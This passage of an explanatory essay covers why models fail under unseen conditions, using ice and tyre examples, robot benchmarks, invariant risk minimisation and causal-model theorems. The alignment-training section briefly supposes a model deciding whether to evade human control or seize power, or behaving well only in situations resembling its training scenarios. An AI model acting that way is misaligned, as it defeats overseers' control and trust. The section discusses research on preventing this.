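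Ice needs different treatment because the correct answer depends on it. If a programmer painted simulated roads white at random but kept the stopping distance at 29 m, the network would learn to ignore ice. The simulator also has to change the friction by realistic amounts. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, so that the randomised versions cover the variation in the real world. They often use networks with memory, which could adapt to ice even without a friction sensor by comparing how hard the car braked with how much it slowed.

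### Examples that break a tie

In the fleet's records, ice always came with winter tyres. A few stops that separate the two can be worth more than thousands that don't. Suppose that at a given speed, ice and winter tyres each change the stopping distance by a fixed amount, and that individual stops vary around the average with standard deviation σ. The records contain N stops in which ice and winter tyres go together and m stops in which they don't, and half of each group are on ice. The best estimate of the effect of ice then has a variance of

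σ²(1/N + 1/m).

If m is 0, there is no estimate. With σ = 10 metres, N = 10,000 and m = 10, the standard error is 3.2 metres. Adding another 10,000 ordinary stops leaves it at 3.2 metres, while adding ten more unusual stops reduces it to 2.2 metres.

A neural network may use rare examples less efficiently than this formula assumes, and the share it needs varies by task, as it did in the coin and maze games.

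### Robots tested on one change at a time

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how well robot programs, called policies, cope with conditions that differ from their training. The robots work at a simulated table, on tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The researchers tested 17 policies and changed one condition at a time, making 22 of the changes before the robot started and 20 while it was working.

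On the unchanged tasks, the policies succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time. Changes made before the task began lowered their average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and changes made during the task lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points. Most policies did well when the instruction was reworded. But one disturbance to how the robot carried out its actions left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less, while the other two succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. Some policies made a grasping motion even though the object was no longer there. The researchers caution that this alone does not prove the policies had memorised their movements.

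Policies seemed to do much worse when changes were combined. In one test, five policies succeeded 70% to 99% of the time under each of two changes alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time under both together. If the two changes had caused failures independently, the success rates would have been 63% to 87%. However, the combination may have made most of the eight tasks practically impossible. A policy that always succeeded at one task and always failed the other seven would score 12.5%, and all five policies scored close to that despite being quite different.

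The researchers then trained one policy further, using ten demonstrations on each of eight tasks, and tested it on different tasks.

| Changed condition | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| State of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Position of the container | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% |

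When nothing is in the way, moving straight to the object and moving along a clear path are the same movement. A few demonstrations with obstacles seem to help by showing the policy which of the two to learn. A change in the camera alters the relation between every image and the right movement, so the policy has much more to relearn. The gains are measured against the original policy, so extra training of any kind could account for part of them.

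### Which factors should alignment training vary?

Some researchers want to similarly broaden alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. A model may get most of this training on chat requests and small tasks, then later have to decide whether to evade human control or how to use an opportunity to gain power. The researchers propose generating many training scenarios about such decisions, with varied settings, lengths and details.

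The main objection to more varied data is that nobody knows which dimensions to vary. An engineer can list speed, friction and tyres, but no comparable list exists for a text prompt. A language model represents each prompt with thousands of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Adding scenarios might cover only a tiny part of that space.

A program can vary the factors on the list independently without covering every combination of them, so the number of combinations is not the main difficulty. Suppose scenarios differ in 20 yes-or-no factors, which gives more than a million combinations, and the program sets each factor at random. After only 30 scenarios, the chance that any two factors have always matched, or always been opposite, is less than one in a million. The network may still need more than 30 scenarios to learn from this variety.

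Randomisation does not help with a factor that nobody listed. For instance, if one program writes all the scenarios, they may share a style that real situations lack. The model could then learn to behave well only in situations that look like the scenarios.

Developers can test part of this by leaving one kind of decision out of training and checking how the model handles it. Some earlier results are encouraging. A language model trained with several language tags followed a new one, and a weather model forecast strong storms in one ocean after learning about them from others. However, the model trained on three of six arbitrary labels failed on the other three. Even a successful test would cover only a kind of decision the developers had thought of.

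### Does scale remove causal confusion?

Larger models trained on much more data might learn the causes, but sceptics argue that scale alone does not remove causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies an outcome for its cause.

Suppose a model predicts stopping distances at 20 m/s from the type of tyre, with no information about the road surface. Cars stop in 30 m on dry road with either type. On ice they need 150 m with winter tyres and 200 m with summer tyres, but drivers always change to winter tyres before the first ice. The records contain equal numbers of winter stops from two countries.

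| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter stops that are on ice | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average distance, winter tyres | 102 m | 54 m | 78 m |
| Average distance, summer tyres | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |

A model of any size that fits the combined records will predict 78 m with winter tyres, which is wrong for both countries. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change this. If the model also receives the country as an input, it can correctly predict 102 m for one and 54 m for the other.

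Using the model to choose tyres would still be dangerous, because drivers would conclude that summer tyres are better all year round. If drivers in country A acted on that conclusion, their average winter stopping distance would rise from 102 m to 132 m. As with the pneumonia model, the predictions stop being accurate once people act on them.

One reply is that language models also read about causes, and people learn most of their science from books too. The models' training text includes statements that winter tyres grip better on ice. But a model might be able to state this fact without using it when it predicts a distance. Another reply is that the true causes give the most compact description of a large enough body of data, so a model should eventually stop relying on accidental correlations. This is speculative, and in the tyre example the records contain nothing that could correct the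 mistake.

Further training during use could correct the model. After a winter of bad advice, the records would include summer tyres on ice, and the data would no longer fit both explanations equally well. By then, however, the advice would already have led to accidents.

Much of the disagreement arises because "scale" can mean either more records of the same kind or more kinds of information. Adding records of the same kind leaves the 78 m figure unchanged, but adding information such as the temperature or a weather report could let the model distinguish ice from dry road. Internet text adds a great deal of such information, so the sceptics' argument is stronger for a narrow model with fixed inputs than for a large language model.

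### Invariance across environments

Winter tyres go with different stopping distances in the two countries, but combining the records hid this difference. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that uses such differences. It keeps data from different environments separate and looks for features on which the same final rule is best in every environment. The paper's opening example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the link between cows and grass varies and the classifier should discard it.

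In their worked example, x₁ is a cause of y, and x₂ is an effect of y:

x₁ = noise with variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1.

The value of σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The table gives the best weights for predicting y in each.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 for x₁, 0.909 for x₂ | 0.048 for x₁, 0.952 for x₂ |

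Only the rule that uses x₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. Ordinary training on the combined data would put a large weight on x₂, because that gives smaller errors. If something later fixed x₂ at a million, the resulting rule's predictions would be wrong by nearly a million, while the rule based on x₁ would work as before.

To train a neural network this way, Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

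Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where R_e(Φ) is the error of network Φ in environment e. The second term measures how quickly the error would change if someone multiplied all the network's outputs by a number w slightly different from 1. If rescaling would reduce the error in one environment, the network is not yet at its best there, and it incurs a penalty whose strength depends on λ.

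"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 17.1% in the test, and one trained with the paper's method scored 66.9%. A network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.0%.

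The method cannot determine the effect of an added input x₃ that was 0 in both training environments. A term kx₃ changes none of the predictions there, so the error and the penalty are the same for every k, and the learned k again depends on the starting weights and weight decay. Colour would have caused a similar problem if it had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, because the link would have looked invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the dialogue that ends their paper, where a student says that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect good predictions outside the range of inputs that the training environments cover.

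Even for factors that do vary, two environments may be too few. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in a linear model the method needs more environments than features whose link with the label varies. For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised error and looks almost perfectly invariant in training, but behaves like an ordinary one in sufficiently different environments. They do not prove that training usually finds such a predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that when several rules are invariant, the method favours the one that does best in training, which may do badly elsewhere.

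### Causal predictors on real data

A modeller who knows which inputs are causes could leave out the rest. Fokoué (2026) gives a theoretical argument for doing so in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is that a predictor will do badly in at least one environment if it uses a feature whose link with the outcome depends on the environment, while a predictor that uses only the causes does not have this weakness.

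Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks using tables of data about health, work, education and politics. They used published research to sort the inputs for each task. Of the 25 inputs for diabetes, they counted four as clear causes, including education and former smoking, and 17 as at least arguable causes, including obesity. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects. They then trained models in some domains, such as particular groups of people, and tested them in others.

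Models that used every input were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Models that used every input also often lost less accuracy in a new domain, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. Models restricted to clear causes lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, where the model again predicted the most common answer. Adding probable effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such inputs. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods, tested on eight tasks, did no better than standard methods that used the arguable causes.

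Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. None was significantly better than the full set, except in the task of predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved the results, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of answering correctly.

The example with x₁ and x₂ shows why these results don't contradict the theory. If σ² rises to 20 but x₂ still responds to y in the same way, a rule trained on both inputs at σ² = 10 has a mean squared error of 0.99, while the causal rule has an error of 20. If a faulty instrument also adds a constant to x₂, the causal rule does better once the constant exceeds about 4.8. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in their simulations that causal inputs did best only after a strong shift.

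Nastl and Hardt conclude that the assumptions of the theory probably don't hold in data of this kind. Causal effects can vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California. Arjovsky wants an assumption to be both roughly true in real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to exploit. Causal invariance is strong enough, but Nastl and Hardt found no sign that it is roughly true in their 16 tasks.

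Nastl and Hardt also suggest why using all the features works. If domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, and each kind has the same outcomes everywhere, the best classifier for one domain is the best for all of them. A first encounter with ice is a different problem, so we can infer little about it from these results. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where causal methods may help, which are predicting deaths in hospital when the clinical information system changes and predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. The second task covers the asthma patients whom a model might send home.

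### Reading an unrecorded cause from the errors

In *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023) study a different gap, in which a cause varied but nobody recorded it alongside the outcome. For example, one laboratory might record lifestyle, blood tests and disease, while another records blood tests and genes but not disease. The second laboratory wants to use its genetic data to predict disease, but no data set contains both genes and disease.

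In a simple linear case,

y = x + c·z,

where x and z are independent. The first data set contains x and y but not z. The best prediction from x alone is x + cμ, where μ is the average of z, so the remaining error, or residual, is c(z − μ). Its third moment, the average of its cube, is

c³ × E[(z − μ)³].

If the residual's third moment is 16 and a second data set shows that the third moment of z around its average is 2, then c³ = 16/2 = 8 and c = 2, even though nobody has observed y and z together.

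The square would be less useful because of measurement noise. Suppose z has a variance of 1 and the noise in y has a variance of 5. The residual then has a variance of 4 + 5 = 9, which would wrongly suggest c = 3. Normally distributed noise is symmetric, so its third moment is 0 and it leaves the 16 unchanged. This works only if z is asymmetric, because otherwise its third moment is also 0.

Guo and colleagues extend this to cases where the effect of z depends on the other causes. They tested the method on artificial data with three independent causes, one of them unrecorded. When the causes interacted in pairs, the method's average squared error was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on complete records and 0.48 for one that replaced the missing cause with its average. The method also did better than models trained on complete records when fewer than about 100 complete records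 were available. Guo and colleagues do not claim that it is robust enough for practical use.

If z never varied in the first data set, the residual from that data contains no information about c. With only dry roads, for example, the residual's third moment is 0, and dividing it by a value of 2 from another set of roads gives c = 0. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that friction has no effect. The method works only if z varied in the same way in both data sets.

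### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result that seems to strongly favour causal models. If an agent keeps its regret (how far its average score falls short of the best possible one) low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and for small regret the model's error grows in proportion to the regret.

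The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent must decide whether to station a tow truck on a road. Stationing the truck loses 1 point, and a skid with no truck nearby loses 10, so an optimal agent stations the truck when the chance of a skid is above 10%. Cars never skid on dry road. An experimenter tells the agent what share of the road is icy and raises that share until the agent starts stationing the truck. If this happens at 25%, the chance of a skid on ice must be 40%, because 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. With enough such tests, the experimenter can recover the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects the score.

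The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's decision does not affect the things that determine its score. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to other environments. The theorem also applies only to agents that cope with changes to every relevant variable, and an agent that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the causal model. The models in Nastl and Hardt's tasks faced far fewer changes, so they could do well without a causal model.

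Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify that model, and the theorem does not guarantee that any training method will find one. Even unlimited records of two variables are generally not enough to tell which one causes the other. An agent that handles ice well must have learned how ice affects stopping distances, but that requirement does not show a developer with only dry-road records how to teach it.

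### Which remedy suits which omission?

The right remedy depends on how the data left the factor out.

| Remedy | Factor never varied | Factor always varied with another | Only part of its range covered | Factor varied but went unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data from the same process | No | No | No | No |
| New data that vary the factor | Yes | Yes, and a few examples may be enough | Yes, if they cover the rest of the range | Only if some input carries a trace of it |
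| Invariant risk minimisation | No | Only if new environments loosen the link | No | Can discard inputs whose link with it varies |
| Third moment of the errors | No | No, because it assumes independent causes | Only if the effect is a straight line | Yes, under strong assumptions |
| A known causal law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a measurement or estimate of the factor |

New data can come from a simulator, but then the simulator must already contain the right causal law, such as the braking formula.
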